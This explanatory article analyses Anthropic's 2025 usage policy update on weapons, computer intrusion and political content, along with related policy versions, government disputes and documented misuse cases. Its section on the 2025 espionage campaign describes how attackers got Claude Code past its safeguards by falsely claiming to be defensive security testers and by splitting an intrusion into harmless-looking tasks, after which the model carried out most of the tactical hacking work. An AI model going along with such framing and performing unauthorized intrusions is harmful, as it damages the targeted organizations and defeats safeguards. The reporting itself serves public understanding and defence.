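# Anthropic's 2025 usage policy update on weapons, cyber misuse and political content

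## What the usage policy is and what the August 2025 update did

Anthropic is the American company that develops the Claude AI models. Its Usage Policy, also called the Acceptable Use Policy, sets out what people and businesses may do with its products. On 15 August 2025, Anthropic published a new version, which took effect on 15 September. It named particular classes of weapon in the weapons ban, gathered the rules on computer intrusion into one section, and replaced a general ban on political campaigning and lobbying with narrower bans on deception, disruption and voter targeting. The current version replaced it on 12 November 2026.

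The policy binds users by contract, because anyone who uses the service accepts Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which include the Acceptable Use Policy. The 2025 text, as quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, applied to anyone able to submit inputs to Anthropic's products, including through resellers. If a bank builds a customer-service assistant on Claude, the policy therefore covers both the bank and the customers who type into the assistant, even if those customers never signed up with Anthropic. Anthropic reserves the right to agree to different limits in contracts with selected government customers.

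### Rules and safeguards

The usage policy is a set of written rules for people who use Claude, so someone who uses it to write ransomware has broken an agreement with Anthropic. The policy doesn't control whether Claude produces the ransomware, which depends on technical safeguards. Anthropic trains its models to refuse some requests. It also runs classifiers, which are separate programs that check the text going into or coming out of the model and can stop an answer the model would otherwise have given.

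Anthropic's description of its Safeguards team, reposted by C# Corner as *Safeguarding Claude*, lists five separate tasks: developing the usage policy, influencing training, testing for harmful outputs, enforcing safeguards in real time and watching for new patterns of misuse.

Anthropic's safeguards don't always match its usage policy. Claude may refuse a biology student's question that breaks no rule, or answer a fraudster's request that breaks several. Adding a clause to the policy doesn't by itself change the model, and Anthropic can add a classifier without changing the rules. In May 2025, for instance, it switched on a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) with its model Claude Opus 4, three months before it announced any change to the policy. Press reports in August then conflated the two. *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns*, a short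 news item, covered the new rules alongside measures for blocking attempts to design chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

The 2025 text allowed Anthropic to block or modify outputs "when inputs violate our Usage Policy", which made a blocked answer sound like a finding that the user had broken the rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* of November 2026 removes that implication by stating that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. Users whose legitimate work is repeatedly blocked in certain fields can apply for adjusted safeguards through a Cyber Verification Program or a Life Sciences Verification Program.

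Anthropic enforces its usage policy by monitoring accounts. *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older Anthropic account of the process, describes tracking metrics on users and customers who break the policy. Certain thresholds trigger automated action or a review, and human reviewers audit the automated systems and decide edge cases. Under the June 2024 text, the penalties were throttling, suspension and termination of access.

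### Five versions since 2023

Rijo reports that the version history Anthropic publishes with the policy lists five versions. There were probably earlier ones, since a copy of Anthropic's September 2023 text on the website of Thomson Reuters, a business customer, is labeled "Version 1.4".

| In force from | Title | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2023 | Acceptable Use Policy | One list of bans for everyone and a second list for businesses |
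| 6 June 2024 | Usage Policy | New title; universal standards for all users; high-risk uses allowed under conditions |
| 26 June 2024 | Usage Policy | Second version within the month |
| 15 September 2025 | Usage Policy | Announced 15 August 2025; changes on weapons, computer intrusion and politics |
| 12 November 2026 | Usage Policy | Announced 8 October 2026; new section on deceptive campaigns; high-risk rules rebuilt; new enforcement clause |

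"The June 2024 text" means the wording dated 6 June.

The 2024 rewrite changed the policy's structure more than the 2025 update did. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) had a separate list of bans for businesses, which included automated decisions about credit, hiring and housing. In June 2024 Anthropic replaced those bans with conditional permissions. A company could use Claude in a hiring tool if a qualified professional reviewed the decision and the company disclosed its use of the model. Anthropic's *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy (now “Usage Policy”)* described this change as setting out more specific risk levels.

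The 2025 text kept the three-part layout. The first part, the Universal Usage Standards, lists prohibitions that apply to all users and all uses, in fourteen sections, up from twelve in the June 2024 text. The second part, the High-Risk Use Case Requirements, covers seven fields in which a bad answer can seriously harm an individual, such as law, healthcare, insurance and finance. Claude may be used in these fields, subject to human review and disclosure requirements. The last part, the Additional Use Case Guidelines, replaced a shorter list of disclosure duties and covers cases such as public-facing chatbots, products for children and AI agents. The changes on weapons, computer intrusion and politics are all in the first part, so they apply to every user, whether an individual or a company.

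### The August 2025 announcement

Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) is a post of about 600 words, published a month before the new rules took effect. Anthropic said it revised the policy to make it clearer and more detailed, and that the changes reflected user feedback, product changes, regulatory developments and its own enforcement priorities.

Anthropic's post gives more detail on some reasons for the update than on others, and it is most specific about product changes. Over the previous year Anthropic had released Claude Code, which works inside a programmer's command line, and Computer Use, which lets the model operate a computer directly. Both are agentic tools, meaning that the model takes actions as well as answering in text. Anthropic gave the risk of malware and large-scale abuse as its reason for the new section on computer systems. On enforcement, it pointed to a March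 2025 threat intelligence report about malicious uses of Claude. The political change responded to feedback from users that the blanket ban got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. Anthropic also cited "regulatory developments" but named no law or regulator, so the post doesn't show which of the changes, if any, a regulation prompted.

The post also omits the weapons change. Anthropic called its list a summary of "some of the changes", and readers had to compare the old and new versions of the policy to find the rest.

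The three main changes differ in kind. The weapons change makes an existing ban more specific. The June 2024 text already banned producing weapons and explosives, and the 2025 clause, which ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* reproduces, adds high-yield explosives and CBRN weapons by name. The change on computer intrusion mostly consolidates existing rules. Bans on unauthorised access and malware were already in the privacy and fraud sections, and Anthropic moved them into their own section and extended them. Only the political change loosens the policy. Anthropic had banned ordinary advocacy and honest lobbying outright, and now allowed both as long as users avoided deception, disruption and voter targeting.

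### Law enforcement and high-risk uses

Anthropic announced two further changes and described both as clarifications. One reworded the rules on police work. Anthropic said the exceptions in the old wording made it hard to see which uses were allowed, and that the new wording "does not change what is allowed or prohibited".

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) supports the complaint about clarity. It banned "any official local, state or national law enforcement application" and then listed exceptions for back-office work such as training, document summaries and accounting, for data analysis to locate missing persons, and for related applications that did not impair anyone's liberty or rights. The 2025 text dropped this structure, and its section heading now covers only "Prohibited Law Enforcement Purposes" rather than law enforcement in general.

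The claim that nothing changed in substance is harder to accept in full, because the new wording reversed the default. The older policy prohibited all official uses except those on its list of exceptions, while the newer one allows any police use it does not ban. For example, the June 2024 text arguably prohibited a detective from using Claude to translate a witness statement, since that is official police work, has nothing to do with a missing person, and is doubtful as a "back office" use. Nothing in the newer policy obviously prohibits it. Anthropic may well have tolerated such uses all along, in which case its statement describes its practice correctly.

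The restrictions that matter most to civil liberties carried over, including those on tracking people without their consent and on censoring content for governments. By November 2026 some had become stricter. Anthropic now bans making or suggesting decisions to investigate, charge or arrest someone. The June 2024 text used the word "determinations" and gave parole and sentencing as examples. Other bans in the same section are looser than they were in June 2024. Inferring people's emotions is now allowed for medical or safety reasons, and the ban on scoring people's trustworthiness applies only where they have neither been notified nor consented.

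In the other clarification, Anthropic stated that the human review and disclosure duties for high-risk uses apply when the model's outputs are consumer-facing, not in dealings between businesses. The June 2024 text already limited mandatory human review to content or decisions "provided to consumers or the general public, or decisions made about an individual". The disclosure duty had no such limit and covered "customers or end users", so a firm selling a legal research tool to other firms could now consider itself exempt from a disclosure duty it arguably had before.

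The new summary makes it unclear how to treat some cases covered by the last few words of the 2024 formula. An employer that uses Claude to rank job applicants is making decisions about individuals, but the applicants never see the model's output. The June 2024 text plainly required human review in this case, and the announcement lists employment among the high-risk fields, but "consumer-facing" is a poor description of an internal ranking.

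Anthropic removed the ambiguity in 2026. The duties now apply to anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation in one of eleven named areas, and the employment entry expressly covers screening and ranking candidates. A qualified person with authority to change the recommendation must review it, and the person it concerns must be told that AI was involved. The duties still do not cover internal drafting and research, or business operations that do not advise or decide about a specific person. Automatically published journalism, a high-risk use since 2024, is no longer on the list.

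### Reception

The update attracted little attention. Technology sites ran short reports that mostly followed Anthropic's own post. Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* led with agents and mentioned the political change second. The Verge compared the old and new text, which brought the weapons wording to public notice. brainai-pro.pages.dev's *Anthropic tightens Claude usage policy, bans CBRN and high‑yield explosive assistance* (2025) summarises The Verge's findings. On Hacker News, a forum where programmers vote on links, the announcement received two points, according to Plushcap's *Usage policy update*.

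In September 2025, a dispute arose over a part of the policy that Anthropic said it had not changed. Semafor reported that federal agencies including the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement were frustrated by the limits on surveillance, and that this had created tension with the Trump administration. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* covered the same dispute and quoted three of the disputed prohibitions, on criminal justice determinations, on tracking people without consent and on identifying content for governments to censor. All three quotations match the June 2024 text word for word, so the agencies were objecting to rules more than a year old. Their complaint is also some evidence for Anthropic's side of the argument about police work, because the agencies evidently did not think the rewording had loosened the rules.

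### From learning to suspecting

Anthropic now revises the policy about once a year. Its *2026 Usage Policy update*, published on 8 October 2026, gave users five weeks' notice and again described most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules. Anthropic wanted the policy's examples to fit the longer and more independent work Claude had taken on since the last revision. It also drew on misuse it had seen over the year in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance, and added controls for when Claude operates physical equipment.

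One change to the enforcement clause affects every user and is more than a clarification. In the June 2024 and 2025 texts, the clause began "If we learn that you have violated our Usage Policy". In the 2026 text, it begins "If we suspect that you may have violated our Usage Policy". Both "suspect" and "may" lower the threshold for enforcement. Anthropic can now also warn a user or limit access, in addition to throttling, suspending or terminating it. Rijo describes the warning and the limit as new, milder options. That is right compared with the 2025 text, but the 2023 policy also included warnings, which Anthropic later dropped.

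Under the older wording, a suspended user could argue that Anthropic could not have learned of a violation because none had taken place. That argument no longer works, because a suspicion can be reasonable and still be wrong. The clause also sets no standard of evidence. It is uncertain how much this changes in practice, since "may" left Anthropic wide discretion under every version and its contracts may already have given it similar freedom. The new wording probably describes enforcement more accurately. Automated monitoring flags accounts that appear to be breaking the rules, and someone then has to decide what to do before the facts are settled. A warning is a sensible response at that point, but the clause does not require Anthropic to start with one.

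## Weapons: naming high-yield explosives and CBRN weapons

Besides naming high-yield explosives and CBRN weapons, the 2025 update extended the existing weapons ban to some steps before and after making a weapon. It also dropped a ban on marketing weapons.

The table compares Anthropic's June 2024 clause with the 2025 wording, as archived in ConductAtlas' *Universal Prohibition on Weapons Development*.

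| Part of the clause | June 2024 text | 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Banned acts | "Produce, modify, design, market, or distribute" | "Produce, modify, design, or illegally acquire" |
| Objects | "weapons, explosives, dangerous materials or other systems" | Unchanged |
| Purpose of the objects | "designed to cause harm to or loss of human life" | Unchanged |
| Deployment | No separate rule | Bans designing or developing "weaponization and delivery processes" |
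| Legal controls | Only a general ban on illegal activity | Bans getting around regulatory controls to acquire weapons or precursors |
| Named weapons | None | High-yield explosives, CBRN weapons and their precursors |
| Evasion | No separate rule | Covers "modifications to evade detection or medical countermeasures" |

Much of the new wording overlaps with the old. The old ban on weapons designed to kill people already covered nuclear bombs, so naming them made the ban more explicit but no wider. The rule on delivery is more useful, because it covers someone who already has a toxic agent and wants to turn it into an aerosol. Medical countermeasures are treatments such as vaccines and drugs, so the last row covers altering a bacterium to survive antibiotics.

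The word "precursors" probably widens the ban. A precursor is a substance used to make a weapon, and it often has ordinary uses too. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a precursor of mustard gas but also an ingredient of some inks and dyes. Under the June 2024 text, Anthropic would have had to argue that thiodiglycol was a dangerous material designed to harm people. The 2025 text has no such test for precursors, so read literally it also covers an ink manufacturer.

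The June 2024 ban did not cover a quarry company that wanted help with a blasting charge, because such charges aren't designed to hurt people. The 2025 text bans developing high-yield explosives for any purpose, with no exception for mining or demolition. Anthropic did not define "high-yield", so the company could not tell whether its charge counted. The clause also leaves "weapons", "dangerous materials" and "precursors" undefined, although Anthropic could have cited the Chemical Weapons Convention's official lists of controlled chemicals.

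The 2025 update loosened the policy by replacing "market, or distribute" with "illegally acquire". The older clause applied to lawful sellers as well as smugglers. The new one applies to unlawful buyers and has no specific rule for sellers, although someone who sells weapons illegally may break other parts of the policy.

### Three requests under three texts

A student might ask Claude for an essay on how Pakistan built its nuclear bomb. All three texts allow this, because writing history is not producing, designing or developing a weapon. None of the weapons clauses has an exception for education or history, so permission depends on a sensible reading of those verbs. Anthropic's 2026 text has exceptions in other sections, for journalism in the one on surveillance and for authorized security research in the one on computer intrusion. If the student then asked for working centrifuge specifications,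 the request would start to look like weapons design, and the 2026 text lists uranium enrichment among its examples.

The 2025 text allows a licensed gun shop to get advertising copy for a new pistol. The June 2024 text banned marketing weapons "designed to cause harm to or loss of human life", which describes most pistols. The relevant section's heading referred to "Illegal or Highly Regulated" goods, but guns are highly regulated, so the heading gave the shop little basis for an exception. The 2026 text also allows the advertisement, because it bans selling weapons only where the sale is illegal.

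Asking for code that lets a drone pick out a person and drop a grenade violates all three versions of the policy. The June 2024 version already prohibited it under a ban on designing systems meant to kill and under a ban in the surveillance section on tracking people without consent, which gave "battlefield management applications" as an example. The 2025 version added the rule on delivery processes, and the 2026 version explicitly names targeting software and armed drones.

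A programmer who asks only for the code that keeps the drone level in wind is a harder case. Under the two older texts, the programmer could argue that a stabilizer is not a weapon. The 2026 text also bans developing "components" for the operation of weapons, so whether the code is allowed depends on whether the drone is armed.

### The missing explanation and AI Safety Level 3

*Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape*, The Verge's comparison of the two policies, described the new version as an expansion of the old ban. That is right about CBRN weapons, but it leaves out the removal of marketing and distribution from the ban.

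Anthropic's announcement didn't mention the weapons change, so it gave no specific reason for it. The most likely explanation is AI Safety Level 3, a set of protections Anthropic had activated three months earlier. They make the model harder to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring its restrictions, and are meant to stop it from helping with CBRN weapons. They also include stronger security against theft of the model.

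Anthropic presented the May 2025 step as a precaution. It had not established that Claude Opus 4 could give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wanted to build a CBRN weapon. But it could not rule this out because of the model's knowledge of the subject, although it had done so for earlier models.

Anthropic had just built filters for CBRN requests, which gave it a good reason to name those weapons in its written rules, though the connection is an inference. The filters also don't explain why the policy names explosives, since the ASL-3 filters were not aimed at conventional bombs. The US military has long grouped "high-yield explosives" with CBRN weapons under the abbreviation CBRNE, and Anthropic may have borrowed the whole category.

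AI Safety Level 3 is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger protections as models become more capable. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes the policy as voluntary and still in force. The policy's thresholds now cover the production of chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and the automation of research. They do not cover radiological and nuclear weapons, although the usage policy still bans both.

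Anthropic weakened the framework in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, argued that Anthropic had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harms. The article lists fraud, malware and the theft of Mexican government data as misuses of Claude. Her criticism applies better to the scaling policy than to the usage policy, which has had rules on fraud and malware since at least June 2024.

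### Government exceptions

The June 2024 and 2026 texts contain the same clause on government customers. It lets Anthropic tailor restrictions to the public mission and legal powers of "certain governmental customers" if it judges that the remaining restrictions and safeguards are adequate. The clause does not list which rules Anthropic can relax, so taken alone it would let Anthropic waive even the weapons ban. It also does not require Anthropic to publish the contracts.

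In mid-2024, Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced exceptions to its usage policy for selected agencies. They could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence where the law allowed it, for example to fight human trafficking, uncover secret influence or sabotage efforts, or spot signs of military action early. Anthropic kept all its other restrictions, including those on disinformation campaigns, censorship, malicious cyber operations and the design or use of weapons. The exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, one step below the level Anthropic later applied to Claude Opus 4.

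A later article in Anthropic's help center repeated most of this and added domestic surveillance to the restrictions that remain. In early 2026, users of LessWrong, an online forum with a strong interest in AI risk, argued over how much the article committed Anthropic to. The thread, *Why is Anthropic is okay with being used for disinformation?*, began when a user noticed that Anthropic was defending only two "red lines" against the Pentagon, on domestic surveillance and on killing without human input. The user concluded that Anthropic had given up its limit on disinformation, and feared that the US military might use Claude to sway European opinion on Greenland.

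Another user objected that the help-center article explicitly kept the ban on disinformation campaigns. The first user replied that the passage begins with "For example". On that reading, Anthropic was describing one possible arrangement, and other contracts could permit what this one prohibited.

The first user was probably right about the wording. The passage gives examples of what Anthropic may agree to, and the usage policy sets no minimum that every government contract must keep. Anthropic could therefore have allowed disinformation, but the thread offered no evidence that it had. A company can also defend two limits in a negotiation because the other side wants them removed, while keeping others that nobody has challenged.

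### Surveillance complaints and the Pentagon conflict

The federal agencies that complained in September 2025 objected to the surveillance limits, which they considered broader than competitors' limits. Gizmodo compared them with OpenAI's rule against "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which may allow monitoring that the law authorizes. Anthropic's rule depended on whether the person tracked had consented, so a warrant might not satisfy it. Anthropic said it had built a version of Claude called ClaudeGov for the intelligence community, and agencies were already using Claude for national security work such as cybersecurity.

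The conflict with the Pentagon was much more serious. According to the court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept contractual bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on 26 February.

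Hegseth responded on 3 March by determining that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk", which excluded it from the systems of the department and its contractors. Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

The Pentagon argued that it could not depend on a supplier able to change the model's guardrails. It said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, raising concern that Anthropic might disable the software. Media reports that Anthropic filed in court linked its concerns to the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no back door or remote "kill switch". It also argued that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety and had denied it proper notice.

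Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because the Pentagon had acted under two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Lin found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". The ruling rested partly on Anthropic's free speech and due process rights, according to *Judge Blocks Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic Over AI Use* (Mills, 2026). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explained that the Pentagon could still reject Anthropic's terms and stop buying Claude, but could not tell its contractors to stop unrelated business with the company.

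The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on 25 September under a broader procurement law from 2018. The law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Two of the three judges held that the law applies even without a bad motive. They accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but reasoned that it reshapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not be expected to keep using an old one. They also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's advocacy.

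Judge Henderson dissented. Because the same law lists acts such as sabotage, she read "manipulate" to mean deliberate subversion and deception. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and put them in a contract. She also warned that the next supplier would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. Her warning is the stronger point against the ruling, because almost every software company updates its products and some will disagree with the government about terms.

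On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion was still in force when he wrote on 20 November. A later win may not restore Anthropic's lost business. In September, Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had nearly finished moving its classified work to other models.

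None of the limits in these disputes came from the 2025 update. The surveillance rules dated from June 2024 or earlier. The closest the update came to adding one was a help-center article, Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, which applied the existing rules to agents and gave examples such as tracking people's movements without notice or consent. The two limits that the Pentagon wanted removed were terms of its contract, and the 2025 weapons clause did not mention autonomous weapons. The update's additions on weapons, such as the wording on precursors and delivery, played no part in either dispute.

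### The 2026 weapons section

Anthropic announced the 2026 text two weeks after the appeals court ruling. The text puts the weapons rules in their own section, "Do Not Develop or Design Weapons", and extends them from making weapons to using them. Anthropic bans developing or operating software for weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement", and mounting weapons on drones, vehicles or any other "unmanned or autonomous platforms". The ban on operating such software matters for agentic use, because a model connected to a weapon could now aim it as well as help to design it.

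The policy no longer uses the phrase "high-yield explosives", which it had included for fourteen months. The section now refers to "explosive or improvised explosive devices", so the rule doesn't depend on how powerful a bomb is. The general ban on weapons and explosives now covers things designed to deliver "lethal or destructive force", while the older texts covered only things designed to harm people. The ban therefore includes weapons meant to destroy buildings or equipment. It may also include a quarry company's blasting charge, since that is designed to be destructive.

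The rules on CBRN weapons now cover acquiring, testing, deploying and planning to deploy them. They also mention "weapons-critical technology", such as the production of fissile material. A separate rule bans modifying biological or chemical agents to "adjust or optimize" properties such as lethality and transmissibility. "Adjust" is broad enough to cover reducing a virus's virulence, which is how scientists make some vaccines. Anthropic presumably doesn't mean to ban vaccine research, but the rule has no exception for it, even for researchers in the Life Sciences Verification Program.

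Arms manufacturers may still use Claude, since Anthropic states that its prohibitions do not exclude any industry as such. A missile company can have Claude draft its payroll reports but not write its guidance software. The section makes no exception for lawful arms production, and the clause on government contracts refers only to governmental customers. Private contractors such as Palantir also use Claude for military work, and the clause leaves unclear whether an exception Anthropic has granted to an agency also covers its contractors.

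## Cyber misuse and AI agents: a section of its own

Anthropic's September 2023 usage policy already banned malware (malicious software), unauthorized access to computers, and phishing, which means using fake messages to trick people into giving up passwords. All three came under a heading on abusive or fraudulent content.

The June 2024 policy spread these bans across several sections. The privacy section banned breaking into computers, along with "spoofing and social engineering", meaning faked identities and tricks that get people to hand over access. The fraud section banned malware, and the critical infrastructure section banned disrupting power grids and getting into voting machines, healthcare databases or financial markets without permission.

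A user could easily overlook a rule in this arrangement. For instance, the ban on taking a shop's website offline was listed under "Do Not Compromise Someone's Privacy or Identity", although such an attack need not expose anyone's data. In 2025 Anthropic gave computer intrusion its own section, "Do Not Compromise Computer or Network Systems". The Verge's comparison, *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape*, highlighted the section's rules on vulnerabilities, malware and denial-of-service tools, each of which went somewhat further than the June 2024 wording.

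A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something the system's owner did not intend. The June 2024 text banned breaking into systems and violating their security, but it didn't mention searching for flaws. Someone who used Claude to find a vulnerability in a company's website but didn't exploit it could argue that they had not violated the policy. The 2025 rule covers discovering vulnerabilities as well as exploiting them.

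The June 2024 malware rule applied to content "that can result in direct financial or psychological harm". Spyware that copies a ministry's files arguably causes neither. The 2025 rule drops that condition for creating malware and also covers distributing it.

A denial-of-service attack floods a server with traffic until it stops responding. The June 2024 text banned violating the "availability" of a network or computer, which describes this attack well. A programmer who only wrote the flooding tool for someone else to use could more plausibly claim that the ban didn't apply. The 2025 rule removes that argument by also covering the people who develop such tools.

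### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic said it was worried that agentic tools such as Claude Code could be abused at scale. A chatbot can give a would-be intruder a script, but an agent can also run the script, read the error message and try again, and one person can run many agents at once.

The March 2025 threat report that it cited, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), led with a political influence operation and then described three cases of hacking or fraud:

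- A skilled developer used Claude to improve tools for collecting leaked usernames and passwords, with the aim of getting into internet-connected security cameras.
- A novice with little coding ability started from a simple script and ended up with a program for generating malware that could evade security software.
- Scammers posing as hiring managers targeted job seekers, mainly in Eastern Europe, and had Claude rewrite their clumsy messages to read like a native speaker's.

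Anthropic banned the accounts involved. It had not confirmed that any of the three schemes succeeded, and it gave no number of victims.

These cases are better evidence for concern about unskilled attackers than for concern about agents. In all three, Claude wrote or polished material for a person to use. Claude made decisions as events unfolded only in the influence operation. Anthropic also closed the accounts months before the new section existed, so it didn't need the section to act.

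### Guidance for agents

Anthropic published its help-center article on agents alongside the update. Anthropic sorted the examples into four groups:

| Group | Examples of what users may not have agents do |
|---|---|
| Surveillance and data collection | Build profiles of people from sensitive characteristics |
| Harmful content | Create websites that imitate real ones |
| Scaled abuse | Spam crisis helplines, overwhelm servers, rig online polls |
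| Unauthorized system access | Install hidden access to a system, enter someone's account with their stored passwords |

The example about stored passwords is specific to agents. An agent that controls a browser may be able to use every password the browser has saved, including those of other people who share the computer.

Anthropic called the article's examples "non-exhaustive illustrations" and said in its announcement that the article was not meant to replace the policy. A user therefore can't defend an attack by pointing out that the article omits it.

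Some examples are also broader than the policy. The article rules out using facial recognition software, without mentioning consent. It also rules out commands that attempt "privilege escalation", which means gaining more control over a system than an account should have. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to find weaknesses by attacking their systems, do this routinely. Since the policy takes precedence, testers with the system owner's permission should still be allowed to do it, but the example doesn't mention this.

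Anthropic promised to add examples as agents became more capable. The 2026 policy itself also includes a general rule that makes users responsible for the agents they build or deploy, including what those agents do through browsers and connected systems. A user is responsible even if their agent enters a stranger's server without being told to.

### The system owner's consent

Security professionals and criminals both scan networks for weaknesses and write code to exploit them. Anthropic distinguishes the two by whether the system's owner has agreed to the work, and in its 2025 announcement it promised to keep supporting "discovering vulnerabilities with the system owner's consent".

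Every version of the policy since June 2024 lets a dentist use Claude to scan the practice's own network for outdated software, because the dentist owns the network. A technician working for the dentist may do the same. The 2025 wording is less clear about rented equipment, such as a cloud provider's server that a company operates for its website but doesn't own. The 2026 text covers this case by exempting work on systems "you own or operate".

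Suppose a customer worries about the security of an online shop and asks Claude to probe its server. The customer plans to warn the shop and won't take anything. The 2025 text still prohibits this, because the shop has not agreed and the rule has no exception for good intentions. Under the June 2024 text, the customer could have argued that this was allowed as long as they only looked.

A bug bounty is a company's offer to pay outsiders who find and report flaws in its systems. The offer gives the company's consent in advance, but only for the systems and methods it lists. If a company invites people to test its mobile app and a tester moves on to the payroll database, the tester is acting without permission.

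Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extortionist who claimed to have received bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. A company that pays for a bug report has not consented to extortion, so these payments would not have made the intrusions permissible.

Consent is a sensible place to draw the line, and computer crime laws often draw it there too. But Claude usually can't check whether the owner has agreed, and has only the user's word for it.

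### The 2025 extortion and espionage cases

Attackers exploited this weakness within weeks of the announcement. In June 2025, Anthropic had already identified a simpler case, a data-extortion operation that it called "vibe hacking" in its August threat report. The attacker entered networks through compromised VPNs, which let users connect to an internal network from outside, and people directed the work throughout. The June 2024 policy already banned this as unauthorized access.

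The later operation was larger, and the attackers left much more of the work to Claude. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025, about when the new rules took effect. Anthropic attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code to target roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and breached a handful.

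Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving.

The operators got Claude to cooperate by lying about consent. They posed as employees of legitimate security firms and said Claude was helping with defensive testing. If that had been true, the 2025 policy would have allowed much of the work. They also divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless.

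The activity lasted long enough to trigger Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began building tools to detect autonomous attacks earlier. Claude's mistakes also slowed the group down, because the operators had to check its results. It sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery.

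### Criticism of Anthropic's account

Many security specialists were unimpressed by the report. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher quoted in CyberScoop, complained that it contained no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as internet addresses or file fingerprints, that other organizations can look for in their own systems. He added that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Anthropic replied that it had shared indicators with technology firms.

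The reply answers only part of the complaint, because sharing indicators directly helps the firms that receive them but doesn't let anyone else check Anthropic's account. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quoted a specialist known as djnn, who objected that little in the report could be verified and that it left out the tools used and what the attackers took. Other companies had published more, including the security firm Volexity, which had released indicators a month earlier in a report on a group it believed was using language models.

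Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further and accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Even if he were right about Anthropic's motive, that would not make the report false, and the missing evidence is a better reason to doubt it.

Academics disagreed mainly about how independently Claude had worked. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen doubted the 90 percent figure and called the operation "a hybrid model", with people supervising the critical decisions. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many of the details plausible but thought Anthropic had probably overstated the autonomy. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks trivial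 but found the AI's coordination of them worrying.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks because Anthropic's percentage refers to tactical work, and its own account has people making the important decisions. A model can do nine-tenths of the labor in an operation that humans still control. Anthropic did exaggerate one figure, the request rate. It first reported "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this a day later to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

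### What the ban can and can't do

These doubts don't change whether the operators broke the rules. Breaking into a company with Claude's help violates the policy whether Claude does half the work or nearly all of it, and whether or not a government is behind it. The policy therefore gave Anthropic clear grounds to close the accounts. The June 2024 version would have too, since it already banned unauthorized access.

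The ban did not deter the operators, and it could not help Anthropic identify who was lying. Closing an account also has limited effect on people who can open another. The policy forbids doing so, but people willing to break into a government agency are unlikely to follow that rule.

Stolen access is even harder to address with a written rule. Anthropic described attackers who stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it against other organizations for about three weeks. Someone with a stolen key has never accepted the terms of service, and closing the account cuts off its rightful owner.

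Misuse continued after the update. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found that the method from the espionage campaign had spread to every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. It found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards against such work. This is some evidence that safeguards prevent more misuse than written rules do, although Anthropic had also restricted access to Mythos.

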